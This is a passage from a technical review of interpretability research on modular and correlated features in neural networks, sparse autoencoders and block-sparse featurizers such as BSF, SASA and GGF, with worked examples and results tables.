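How the factors combine in the input also matters. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, extended the theory to inputs that are linear mixtures of the factors. If two factors change the input in similar directions, the penalty on weights pushes their codes together, so neurons may mix factors they would otherwise separate. In other cases, neurons may separate factors they would otherwise mix. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) explains specialised neurons differently, proposing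 that they help simple networks learn tasks that no single low-dimensional embedding can handle.

### Missing blocks in a neuron correlation matrix

When activity can't be negative, rotating the code takes more energy, which favors modules that line up with neurons. Tanh neurons can be negative and need no added constant, so in the two-factor example the modular and mixed codes would use the same energy. This fits the difference between softplus and tanh networks, although the theory covers linear autoencoders, and Saha and colleagues list no energy penalty for their recurrent networks. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* reports a similar divide on other tasks. ReLU and sigmoid networks, whose neurons can't be negative, behaved like each other and differently from tanh networks. Sigmoid neurons level off at high inputs just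 as tanh neurons do, so levelling off alone can't explain the difference.

A correlation matrix of neurons can therefore lack blocks even though the network has modules. Rotating the roundness and redness example to its principal components hides both blocks. But if one task needs only roundness and another only redness, a researcher can reverse the rotation to get two parts that can be removed separately. Every embedding has a rotation that hides its blocks, so researchers can't rule out modules just because they find no blocks.

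The two-factor data sets show that the matrix can also mislead when neurons are the right units. In the second data set, the two modular neurons have a correlation of 0.6, so a clustering algorithm might put them in one block even though they represent different factors. In the third, the two mixed neurons have a correlation of zero and look separate, even though each represents both factors.

Gokhale compares MonoCon with an ordinary head whose heat map has no blocks, but a rotation might reveal modules in that head too. A researcher could search both embeddings for parts whose removal harms recognition of only one of CIFAR-100's broader groups of classes. If a rotation separated the groups equally well in both embeddings, MonoCon's advantage would be that its modules are visible without a search. Saha and colleagues leave open whether modules at any of the three levels make a network more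 robust.

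## Correlated features in sparse autoencoders

Saha and colleagues chose two functions in advance and searched for subspaces that separate them. Features can also form groups without any search, because some features tend to occur together in the training data. For example, a passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. If each word is a feature, the features' correlation matrix has blocks before training begins. Training may or may not reproduce these blocks in the network's feature directions. The correlations also affect how well an SAE can recover the separate features.

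### Ten thousand words in a narrow bottleneck

Prieto and colleagues chose the true features themselves, because in most networks nobody knows what they are. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common words such as prepositions. They divided the text into samples of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded only which words appeared in each sample. Each of the 1.6 million training samples is therefore a list *f* of 10,000 ones and zeros.

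An autoencoder compresses this list into an embedding of *m* numbers and rebuilds it:

rebuilt f = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Column *i* of *W*, written wᵢ, is the direction of word *i*. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and *b* adds a constant to each reading. Unlike an SAE, this network has a hidden layer that is smaller than its input and output layers.

### How overlap can help

Before the ReLU step, the reading of word *i* is

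‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ, summed over all other words *j*

This sum is the interference that attackers exploit. But if words *i* and *j* usually occur together, most of the interference from *j* comes when *i* is present, and it then moves the reading for *i* in the correct direction.

Suppose that "December" and "Christmas" usually occur together and share one dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. When both are present, the reading of "Christmas" is ½ from itself plus ½ from "December", which gives the correct value of 1. If their correlation is 0.9 and their variances are equal, the shared dimension keeps 95% of the variance, compared with 50% for two uncorrelated words. When "December" occurs alone, however, both readings are ½, and the network needs a negative constant to remove the false "Christmas".

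The same holds for larger groups. Without the ReLU step, the best network keeps the *m* largest principal components of the data, and WᵀW is the projection *P* onto them. If the data have no variance outside those components, the network rebuilds every word exactly, so the interference must supply whatever the word's own signal leaves out:

interference on word i = (1 − Pᵢᵢ) fᵢ

Here fᵢ is measured from its mean. The interference is proportional to the feature. A few components describe real text only approximately, but the ReLU step can remove some of the remaining errors.

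Sharing also needs smaller weights. The squared weights of the projection add up to *m*, while those of a network that represents each word at full strength and filters out the interference add up to about 1 per word. For 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the totals are 200 and about 10,000. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours sharing.

The trained networks relied on context. When the input contained only "Beatles" or a band member's surname, the network could hardly reconstruct the word. In real passages, its reconstructions accounted for more than half of the variance of these words. Other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation samples that contained it.

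### When clusters and circles appear

With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clear clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. They found similar clusters with a second text collection and in a small transformer. Their evidence is two-dimensional maps made with three different methods. Maps can show that clusters exist, but a block score would have made it easier to compare networks of different widths.

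A word can fall in the right cluster even when the network barely represents it. Words for which the network recovered less than 30% of the variance still formed meaningful clusters. Finding a rare disease among the medical words therefore doesn't show that the network represents that disease, because it might represent only that a passage is about medicine.

In the text, January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the two largest principal components of the month data already arrange the months in order around a circle. The month directions in a network with 1,000 dimensions formed the same circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such circles to a symmetry: how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. The principal components of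 any table with this property are waves around the year. Two of these waves peak once a year, a quarter of a year apart, and together they give each month's horizontal and vertical position on a circle.

Karkada and colleagues also found that the geometry remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that also affects which other words appear. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including one that arranges musical chords in the circle of fifths.

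The months form a block within the vocabulary, but the block has no natural subdivisions. Correlations between months fall gradually with distance around the year, so a clustering algorithm that splits the block further has to cut the yearly cycle at arbitrary points.

Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on 12 artificial features with the same circular pattern to see when such a circle disappears. The networks reproduced the circle when they had fewer than six dimensions, arranged the features in opposite pairs when they had six to ten, and gave every feature its own direction at right angles to the others when they had 12. In the text networks, widening the bottleneck put the months at right angles to one another, but the first ten Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern, so one network can contain both arrangements.

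### Orthogonal groups in toy models

Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features tend to become orthogonal. One of their networks stored 20 features in ten dimensions, in two sets of ten whose features were all active or absent together. The directions within each set were nearly at right angles, while directions from different sets overlapped. A co-activation matrix of these features would show two blocks, but in the cosine matrix those blocks would be near zero off the diagonal. When there were too few dimensions for right angles, correlated features lay side by side. If they were also active often, they merged into a single direction.

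The toy data were harder to compress into a few shared components because the strengths of the features in a set varied independently, even though the features switched on together. If each set is active on 5% of inputs, the correlation between two features in a set is about 0.74, and the ten largest principal components of all 20 features account for about 87% of the variance.

A network with ReLU can do better by giving the first set ten directions at right angles and the second set the ten opposite directions. When only the first set is active, the readings for the second set are zero or negative, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Errors occur only when both sets are active, which happens on 0.25% of inputs if the sets are independent.

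Three conditions therefore affect which arrangement appears:

| Condition | Related features overlap | Features become orthogonal or form opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the data | mostly in a few components | spread over many components |
| Bottleneck | narrow | wide |
| Weight decay | strong | weak or absent |

Longer text samples also favoured overlap, because fewer components then held 95% of the variance. Prieto and colleagues don't have a formula for when one arrangement replaces the other. Stevinson's team found that weight decay also reduces the effective dimension of image networks and makes attack patterns follow the overlaps between classes more closely. Weight decay may therefore produce both semantic clusters and overlaps that an attacker can use.

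### Sorting features by shared subspace

A cosine matrix shows its blocks only in a suitable order. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, propose a method that needs no ordering. It uses the matrix

F = WWᵀ = Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ

Because *F* is a sum over all features, renumbering them leaves it unchanged.

Their example has five features, each represented by a vector of length 1 in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" point to the corners of an equilateral triangle in a horizontal plane, while "heads" points up and "tails" points down. Multiplying by *F* stretches every horizontal vector by 1.5 and every vertical vector by 2, so the horizontal plane and the vertical line are the eigenspaces of *F*. The method calculates how much of each feature's squared length lies in each eigenspace, which here separates the rock-paper-scissors features from the coin-toss features.

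Dividing a feature's squared length by its stretch factor gives the share of a dimension it uses. This share is 2/3 for "rock" and 1/2 for "heads", and the five shares add up to 3, the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when the sum of the shares equals the number of dimensions, every feature lies in a single eigenspace. In 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each, the sum came close to this limit, although a few very sparse features spread over several eigenspaces.

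But one eigenspace can contain several blocks. For the two pentagons at right angles from the first section, *F* stretches the whole four-dimensional space by 2.5, so the method puts all ten features in one group. It also fails to separate semantic clusters in the ideal linear network, where *F* is the identity matrix however tightly the words cluster, so every word lies in the same eigenspace. A second step compares the inner products within an eigenspace with those of known symmetric shapes, but clusters of real words are unlikely to match such shapes exactly.

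*F* also depends only on the weights, so it can't show whether features share a subspace because they are related or because they seldom occur together.

### Co-active features in Gemma

As mentioned in the first section, Li and colleagues compared co-activation with cosine similarity for SAE features. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and 50,000 documents, taking up to four 256-token stretches from each. They counted a feature as present in a stretch if its activation rose above 1 at any token.

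They compared five measures of co-activation, and the phi coefficient gave the groups that best matched the feature directions. Phi is the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Suppose two features each appear in 100 of 10,000 stretches. If they are unrelated, they will share about one stretch, and phi will be about 0. If they share 50, phi is 0.49. Simple matching, which also counts stretches where both are absent as matches, rises only from 98% to 99%.

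Spectral clustering with phi divided the dictionary into a group for code and mathematics and a group for English text. When the clustering used three groups, the English group split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

The researchers compared these groups with clusters based on cosine similarity, and also trained a linear classifier to predict a feature's co-activation group from its direction. On held-out features, the classifier outperformed classifiers given random directions by 74 standard deviations.

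With about 16,000 features, even a modest match would be many standard deviations from chance, so neither test shows how closely direction and co-activation agree. The groups are also so broad that knowing a feature belongs to the code group tells a person little about what activates it. Li and colleagues don't explain what causes the match. Helpful overlap between correlated features is a plausible cause, but nobody has tested it in this model.

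### Clustering GPT-2 features by context

In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) sorted 2,048 SAE features from GPT-2 Small into ten clusters. For each feature, they drew a graph of the 30 tokens that appeared most often near its strong activations, and linked tokens that appeared there together. They then grouped the features by the shapes of their graphs.

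To score the clusters, they labelled each feature as symbolic (mainly punctuation), alphabetic, numeric or mixed, based on its tokens. Overall purity is the share of features whose label matches the most common one in their cluster. Alphabetic purity is the average purity of clusters with an alphabetic majority.

| Features grouped by | Overall purity | Alphabetic purity |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs of tokens | 0.760 | 0.516 |
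| Cosine between directions | 0.754 | 0.000 |
| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 |

Nine of the ten graph clusters had a symbolic majority. If every cluster has a symbolic majority, overall purity equals the share of symbolic features in the sample. This almost certainly explains the 0.754 for cosine, so a single cluster holding all the features would score about as well. The graphs improve on this by less than one percentage point, and simple token counts do much better.

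When Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues shuffled the labels on the graphs' nodes as a control, mean purity over ten random starts rose from 0.757 to 0.768. Removing the links lowered alphabetic purity to zero, so the links carry some information. But the scores are based only on the kinds of characters in the tokens, and the text was an artificial mixture of templates in 13 styles.

### What correlation does to the dictionary

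SAE training can also create groups that the network doesn't contain. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions and are often active together at equal strength. A dictionary with one entry per feature needs both entries to reconstruct those inputs' embeddings. A single entry pointing halfway between them can do the same with a lower penalty on active entries. A large dictionary can hold all three. The middle entry has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others, so the cosine matrix shows a block even though the two features are orthogonal. The co-activation matrix may not show this block, because the middle entry is active in place of the other two.

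Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, study how much co-occurrence an SAE can tolerate. For every ordered pair of features *i* and *j*, they calculate

(inputs that contain both i and j) / (inputs that contain i)

and call the largest value ρ₂. They prove that the data determine the feature directions, apart from small errors and the possible splitting of one feature into several, if ρ₂ is much smaller than 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of features. The proof also requires that each input contains only a few features, that features are reasonably strong when present, and that their directions are nearly at right angles.

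A further proof shows that a simplified training method finds these directions, but it needs more assumptions. The directions must be random draws from a normal distribution, the SAE must be wide enough, and no feature can be much rarer than the rest.

An experiment with 256 artificial features in 48 dimensions supports the threshold. Each input contained three features, and the SAE had 2,048 entries. Here 1/√*n* is 0.0625, and the share of features the SAE recovered fell sharply as ρ₂ approached that value. Because the experiment used only one value of *n*, it doesn't test whether the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

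Real language almost certainly breaks the condition. For 16,000 features, the threshold is about 0.8%. A feature active on 1% of inputs exceeds it even if it is independent of every other feature, because it still appears in 1% of the inputs that contain any one of them. In the feature families of O'Neill and colleagues, a broad parent feature is active whenever one of its children is, which would make ρ₂ equal to 1. The clusters in the bag-of-words networks also conflict with the requirement of nearly right angles. SAEs still find many recognisable features in language models, so exceeding the threshold removes the guarantee without ruining the whole dictionary.

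Groups of SAE features may be more reliable than single features. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Papadimitriou and colleagues in which such groups stayed stable across training runs.

### Changing a model through groups

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) provides the best evidence that grouping features helps someone change a model. The study grouped SAE features that activate together into components, then switched off whole components. On questions about countries, removing the component for a country shifted the model's top predictions to the capitals of other countries. Removing the component for the type of fact made country names more likely. The two components therefore affected the model's answers differently, much as in a double dissociation.

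However, the researchers selected components partly because their effects were predictable. The results show that some groups can be used to control the model, but not how often groups chosen only by co-activation would work. The fairest test of whether grouping itself helps would compare switching off a group with switching off the same number of features chosen one at a time.

Some changes to a model's behavior may require altering groups of features far too large for a person to inspect. Ivanov and colleagues cite a study by Prakash and colleagues in which researchers had to switch off 2,538 SAE features to change whether a Gemma model refused requests. When the researchers suppressed the first features, others became active in their place.

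The Gemma co-activation study, the GPT-2 clustering and the work on the co-occurrence threshold did not test whether their groups help a person predict or change what a model does. Prieto and colleagues did intervene on networks, but ones whose geometry doesn't come from correlated features. One network learned to give the compass direction between two American cities. Every pair of cities occurred together equally often, yet the network stored their coordinates like a map. Keeping only the internal directions that encode the coordinates gave 93.2% accuracy, compared with 97.9% for the full network, while removing them reduced accuracy to 22.4%. Engels and colleagues altered the circular representations of weekdays and months in two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found that both rely on them to calculate dates.

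## Dictionaries built from blocks of directions

The weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found lies in a plane, so describing a point on it takes two numbers. Each entry in an ordinary SAE dictionary is a single direction, so the SAE must either combine several entries or cut the circle into pieces and give each piece its own entry. If each entry is instead a block of directions, one entry can represent the whole circle. Grouping directions is an older idea than SAEs, and several studies from 2026 develop it for interpreting neural networks.

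### How an SAE cuts up a circle

Suppose a concept's embeddings lie on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE uses one entry per input. An entry reconstructs a point in its own direction exactly, and a point at an angle α from that direction with an error of sin α. With *N* evenly spaced entries, the largest error is sin(π/*N*), so keeping it below 0.1 takes 32 entries. Two perpendicular directions would reconstruct every point exactly if both could be active at once and their coefficients could be negative.

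The number of dictionary entries needed to represent a feature rises quickly with the feature's dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that for a feature of radius *t* that fills *d* dimensions, the number of entries needed to reach an error of ε using one entry at a time grows at least as fast as (t/ε)ᵈ⁻¹. Halving the error doubles this lower bound for a circle (*d* = 2) and quadruples it for a sphere (*d* = 3).

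Training can favour fragments even when the SAE is allowed to combine entries. As with two correlated features, an extra entry aimed halfway between two perpendicular directions can replace both at a lower penalty, because it needs a value of 1 while theirs add up to 1.41. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such entries lowers the training loss in SAEs that penalise the sum of the entries' values, but their proof doesn't cover SAEs that fix the number of active entries. For those, *Structuring Sparsity* similarly argues that one local direction takes up only one of the allowed active entries, while two shared directions take up two.

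In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for this in practice. They call such curved, low-dimensional shapes manifolds, and found them in the language model Llama 3.1-8B for concepts including days, colours and ages. An SAE captures a manifold if the same few entries are active for every point on it, and shatters the manifold if each entry covers one piece. The trained SAEs mostly fell between the two, with many redundant entries active in changing combinations, which they call dilution.

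Shattering also hides the concept from a search for blocks of co-active entries. If 32 entries each cover a separate, equal arc of a circle, no two are ever active together, and the correlation between any two is −0.03. A co-activation matrix would show 32 nearly unrelated entries. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model in which a strong tendency not to be active together also counts as a sign that two entries belong together. On artificial data, the model's table of couplings had blocks that matched the true manifolds.

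### Encoding one input with three blocks

*Structuring Sparsity*, published in June 2026, builds the groups into the dictionary from the start. Its block-sparse featurizer (BSF) multiplies an embedding *x* by a table of weights and divides the result into blocks z₁, z₂ and so on, each with a few numbers. It calculates the length of each block (the square root of its summed squares), keeps the *k* longest and sets the rest to zero. Each block has its own set of directions D, and the rebuilt embedding is

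z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …, summed over the kept blocks

For example, take a four-dimensional embedding and three blocks of two directions. Block 1 holds the first two axes and block 2 the last two. Block 3 overlaps with both, with the directions (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2. If the encoder takes inner products with these directions, the input (3, 4, 0.5, 0) gives:

| Block | Numbers | Length | Kept if *k* = 1 |
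|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 | 5.0 | yes |
| 2 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | no |
| 3 | 2.47, 2.83 | 3.8 | no |

The rebuilt embedding is (3, 4, 0, 0), which loses 1% of the squared length. The length of block 1 measures how strongly its concept is present, and the ratio of 3 to 4 gives the position on the circle. The input (−4, 3, 0.5, 0) would give block 1 the same length but a position a quarter turn further around the circle. A BSF allows negative numbers because an ordinary SAE would set the −4 to zero.

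As in independent subspace analysis, the two numbers inside a block have no individual meaning. To interpret a block, the researchers find the principal components of all its contributions and colour each part of an image by its position along the first three components.

The design follows from a model of the data. Suppose that each block is usually off and that, when it is on, every position within some maximum length is equally likely. With random noise added, the most probable code is then the one that minimises

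½ × (squared error) + λ × (number of active blocks)

Finding the exact minimum is too slow in general, so the researchers tried three approximations:

- The Vanilla BSF learns its encoder and its directions separately and keeps the *k* longest blocks.
- The Grassmannian BSF makes the directions inside each block perpendicular and uses the same directions to encode, as in the example, with one learned number to correct the overall scale.
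- The Group Lasso BSF has no fixed *k*. It shortens every block by a learned threshold and drops those that reach zero. With a threshold of 1, block 1 in the example shrinks to (2.4, 3.2), block 3 also survives, and block 2 disappears.

### Recovering known shapes

The first test used artificial embeddings built from known features. The researchers placed 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half the features were straight lines, and the other half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each input was the sum of four features. For each feature, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence, then measured how much of the feature's variance that block alone could reconstruct.

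The three BSFs recovered between 0.93 and 0.97 of the variance. An ordinary SAE recovered about 0.53, even though it could use as many entries as the feature had dimensions. The best possible reconstruction from the true subspaces reached 0.99.

Two existing methods that also use groups of directions scored 0.71 and 0.38. The method that scored 0.38 assumes that each embedding comes from one group, so it can't describe a sum of four features. When the researchers let it add groups together, it reached 0.88. The test data are sums of low-dimensional shapes, as BSFs assume, so the test shows that a BSF works when its assumptions hold, but not that real networks satisfy them.

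### Description length

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so *Structuring Sparsity* compares dictionaries by how briefly they describe its embeddings. Imagine sending an embedding to someone at a fixed level of accuracy. The cost in bits is

log₂(number of ways to choose *k* of *G* blocks) + code + remaining error + share of the dictionary

The code is the numbers inside the active blocks, and all the embeddings share one dictionary, which is sent once. Specifying which 16 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 148 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same 12,288 directions and 48 of them active would need about 449 bits to specify which are active. Larger blocks leave less error to send but need more numbers.

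The researchers applied this to DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. They allowed an error of 20% of the variance, since errors of that size hardly worsened the performance of classifiers trained on the embeddings. Grassmannian blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and they beat single directions for every dictionary size and every *k*.

This is moderate evidence for blocks. The best block size for the Vanilla BSF was between one and three, so single directions were sometimes best. The differences near the minimum were small, and the researchers trust only the general trend. The comparison also fixed the number of active blocks, so a BSF with 48 active directions (16 blocks of three) was compared with an SAE with 16.

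In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun gave each block up to 16 directions to find out how many dimensions a concept has. They then calculated each block's stable rank, which compares the block's total variation with the variation along its strongest direction. Two equally strong directions give a stable rank of 2. The average stable rank levelled off between two and four. They suggest that visual concepts have few dimensions because images are projections of a three-dimensional world.

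However, the number of directions a block uses depends on the measure. Stable rank gives little weight to weak directions. By effective rank, which gives them more weight, Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about ten of their 16 directions. The figure of two to four therefore counts the strong directions in a block, which may also use many weaker ones.

### Curves, shadows and pretzels

The clearest example of a recovered shape comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier researchers had found neurons that each respond to curves within one range of angles, and SAE entries that respond to most of the angles between those ranges. A single Grassmannian block responded to curves at every angle.

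As a curve was rotated through a full circle, the block's contribution traced a closed loop, which the researchers split into waves. The wave that repeats once per turn accounted for 59% of the variance, the one that repeats twice for 18%, and the one that repeats three times for 12%. The wave that repeats twice has the same value when the curve is turned upside down, which may explain why some neurons respond to both orientations.

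Any closed loop can be written as a sum of waves, so the extra waves might have been noise. To check, the researchers kept the main wave, replaced everything else in the input with noise of the same strength, and passed the result through the same block. The waves that repeat two and three times then each held only 0.04%. The network's response contained even more of both waves than the block did, so the block had not created them.

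Other blocks followed properties that don't belong to any one object. The researchers rendered 12 objects while moving a simulated sun, then searched DINOv3's blocks for ones that changed with the light. For all 12 objects, one block's length followed the brightness of the scene and another's followed the amount of shadow. This shows that such blocks exist, but it is little evidence of how common they are, because the researchers searched for them.

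To test control, the researchers trained a BSF on Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text. They asked for a pretzel and fixed the pretzel block at different positions during the first steps of generation, which produced pretzels with different twists and knots. In similar grids of hats and cups of coffee, the images changed gradually from one to the next, but the two axes had no separate meanings. The evidence for control is the images, and the researchers give no score that compares blocks with SAE directions.

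### SASA: blocks with a penalty on rank

*Structuring Sparsity* suggests that blocks may be a poor match for language. Dalili and Mahdavi tested them there with a similar method, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA). A designer still sets the maximum block size, but SASA adds a penalty meant to let each block use fewer directions. If block *k* encodes with the weights Eₖ and decodes with Dₖ, the penalty is

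λ × Σ ‖DₖEₖ‖∗

The norm ‖·‖∗ adds up how much the block's combined map stretches space in each independent direction. Every direction in use adds to the penalty, so training should drop directions that barely improve the reconstruction.

The main theorem applies to one feature whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace. It assumes that the blocks are large enough, that only one is allowed to be active at a time, and that λ is positive but not too large. Every best solution then sends almost all the inputs to a single block that spans the whole subspace, because if two blocks split the inputs, the same directions would be penalized in both. The theorem doesn't cover several features at once or guarantee that training finds the best solution.

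The penalty worked only partly. On artificial data with blocks of ten directions, it reduced the effective rank of blocks that represented one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still about four times the correct value of 1. Blocks for eight-dimensional features kept an effective rank of 7.9.

Dalili and Mahdavi also compared SASA with three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 Small, all with 24,576 directions and about 120 active numbers per token. They measured absorption, in which a feature's usual entries stay off because other entries are active instead, for first letters and for ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and countries. For instance, an entry for words that start with S may stay off for "snake" because a more specific entry is active. They also tested whether the member present can be identified from the entries that detect its family, using one SASA block of six directions or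 up to six SAE entries.

| Measure (%) | SASA | Best of three SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions preserved | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| First-letter absorption (lower is better) | 11.3 | 21.7 |
| Family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9 | 46.4 |
| Family member identified | 86.2 | 68.9 |
| Activity predicted from a written description | 83.2 | 88.4 |

The advantage on concept families held across dictionary sizes and numbers of active entries, although it was tiny in one setting. The first-letter advantage disappeared in several settings.

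SASA did worst on the measure closest to human understanding, the accuracy of a language model's written descriptions. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a block combining several related meanings is harder to sum up in one description. The test also used only a block's overall strength and ignored the position inside the block, which is the extra information a block offers.

The best evidence that SASA's blocks matter to the model comes from Mistral-7B, a larger language model. Dalili and Mahdavi chose one block for months and one for weekdays, then removed each from the embedding at prompts where the model was about to name a month or a weekday:

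| Block removed | Probability of a month (%) | Probability of a weekday (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 90.0 |
| Months | 40.9 | 88.9 |
| Weekdays | 84.7 | 45.2 |

This is a clear double dissociation. In prompts where the model was unlikely to name a month or weekday, adding the corresponding block's direction raised the probability that it would name one from about 5% to about 80%.

### Features that still split

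A block large enough to represent a whole concept may still capture only part of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained Grassmannian BSFs on a similar collection of 128 artificial features. They used 256 blocks of three directions each and kept four blocks per input. This setup should be close to ideal, since the features have at most three dimensions and appear four at a time.

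| Method | Variance recovered, independent features | Variance recovered, correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single entries | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, entries grouped afterwards (two methods) | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The BSF was clearly better, particularly when features often occurred together. Grouping SAE entries after training relies on which entries are active together, so it can merge separate features that often occur together. But 0.77 is well below the 0.93–0.97 in the original test, where the scores were for each method's best settings.

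The main cause was that features split across blocks. Some needed two blocks before the reconstruction reached 0.8, and others didn't reach it with eight. This happened even when the features were independent, so correlations in the data can't explain it. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained the same BSF from ten random starting points. Lines, spheres, spirals and doughnut shapes nearly always fitted into one block. Other shapes split in some runs, but every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run.

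Changing the number of blocks didn't stop features from splitting. They still split with 128 blocks, one per feature, and with 512. Keeping eight blocks per input instead of four made every feature split.

The two halves of a split feature were nearly at right angles. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks in a pair began to respond to the feature at about the same time, and their directions grew more alike before moving apart. By the end, each held a part of the feature that the other missed, so removing either would have increased the error. The researchers say they don't fully understand why this happens. The near-right angles make split features hard to detect, because in a table of cosines the halves would look like two separate blocks with almost no overlap.

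Their fix, Tournament Top-K, changes how the BSF chooses blocks during training. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any that overlaps by more than 0.1 with one already chosen. Two blocks that share a feature are then chosen at different times, so each learns to rebuild the whole feature alone and they become more alike. Once their overlap passes 0.5, the block that has more often been chosen over the other keeps the feature permanently. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

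Jerpelea and Ananthram report this gain only for artificial features with randomly chosen directions. In real networks, related features can overlap for good reasons, as Prieto and colleagues found for words. A rule against overlapping blocks might then suppress one of two concepts that are both present.

Blocks of a fixed size also cause the opposite problem. A block of three directions can hold three unrelated one-dimensional features, and the researchers saw this happen. They tried mixing blocks of one, two and three directions, hoping that training would match each feature to a block of the right size. The usual selection rule chose the larger blocks too often because they tend to be longer, and correcting for size made it choose the smallest blocks too often. Two other rules also failed. The right assignment would have had a lower loss, but a feature that started in the wrong block early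 in training couldn't move without first raising the loss.

Splitting also occurs in real networks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Most features were spread over several blocks, so they had to remove many blocks at once to see an effect. This makes the estimate that visual concepts have two to four dimensions less reliable. Measuring one block underestimates a concept's number of dimensions if the concept occupies two blocks, and may overestimate it if the block holds several concepts.

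### Guiding blocks with labelled objects

One response to splitting is to specify what some of the BSF's blocks should contain. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, November 2026) used photographs in which people had outlined objects such as birds and doughnuts. For each kind of object, GGF initializes one block with the strongest directions in DINOv3's embeddings of that object. Two extra loss terms then train a chosen block to reconstruct the difference between the object and its surroundings, and to be active only on the object.

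To test whether blocks had consistent meanings, Chang and Krutsylo trained versions with 75 blocks and took the six image regions that activated each block most. Language models that weren't told which method was used judged whether pairs of regions shared a specific meaning, such as an object part or a material. The comparison included SLiCS, an earlier method with one group of directions per category, and a Vanilla BSF with GGF's extra loss terms but not its starting directions.

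| Method | Coherent pairs, all categories guided (%) | Coherent pairs, half guided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF (no guidance) | 59.9 | 60.4 |
| Vanilla BSF with object losses | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| SLiCS | 83.4 | – |
| GGF | 93.4 | 79.9 |

GGF's gain over the unguided BSF is large and consistent across seven training runs. The gain is smaller when GGF has labels for only half of the categories, but GGF still detects objects without labels better than the unguided BSF does. For those objects, the best single GGF block detected 66.1% of the images that contained them, compared with 57.2% for the unguided BSF, with nearly the same false-alarm rate.

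Guidance reduces splitting but does not eliminate it. In larger versions with 4,096 blocks, one GGF block reconstructed 42.8% of the difference between an object and its surroundings, twice the Vanilla BSF's 21.4%, but more than half of the difference still lay outside the chosen block. Guidance also lowered the variance explained by the whole dictionary from 80.4% to 76.9%.

### Users and robustness

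The tests of these dictionaries measure compactness, recovered shapes, consistent meanings and control over a model's output, but not whether people understand a network better with blocks than with single directions. A block could even be harder to use, because reading it takes several numbers, and the principal components that researchers choose as coordinates might not match properties a person would name. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that a learned subspace doesn't come with meaningful coordinates and that they often rely on manual inspection.

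An experiment like the slider test by Ross and colleagues could give some volunteers a map of one block and others the same number of SAE entries for the same concept. Both groups would then predict how the network responds to new images. This would show whether the shape inside a block helps people, and how long it takes them to learn it.

Describing a network with blocks doesn't make the network more robust. A BSF, SASA or GGF is trained on a finished network's embeddings and doesn't change the network's weights, so the network's answers to clean, damaged and attacked inputs stay the same. They would change only if someone replaced the network's embeddings with the dictionary's reconstructions. Inserting ordinary SAEs in this way can weaken some attacks on language models, but the studies of block dictionaries did not test attacks on a model modified this way.

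*Structuring Sparsity* reports that as DINOv3's embeddings were rounded more coarsely, classification stayed accurate until the rounding had removed about 20% of the variance, and depth estimation until about 10%. These limits depend on the tasks and the original embeddings, so they would be the same without any blocks.

Chang and Krutsylo ran the closest thing to a robustness test of the blocks themselves, by rotating, resizing and brightening images of six kinds of object. Under the worst of these changes, the recognition score (average precision) was 80.9% for GGF and 80.5% for the Vanilla BSF with object losses. The Vanilla score varied by 1.2 points between runs, so GGF's starting directions made no clear difference to recognition. However, GGF's blocks rebuilt more of the difference between object and background than the Vanilla blocks did under every change.
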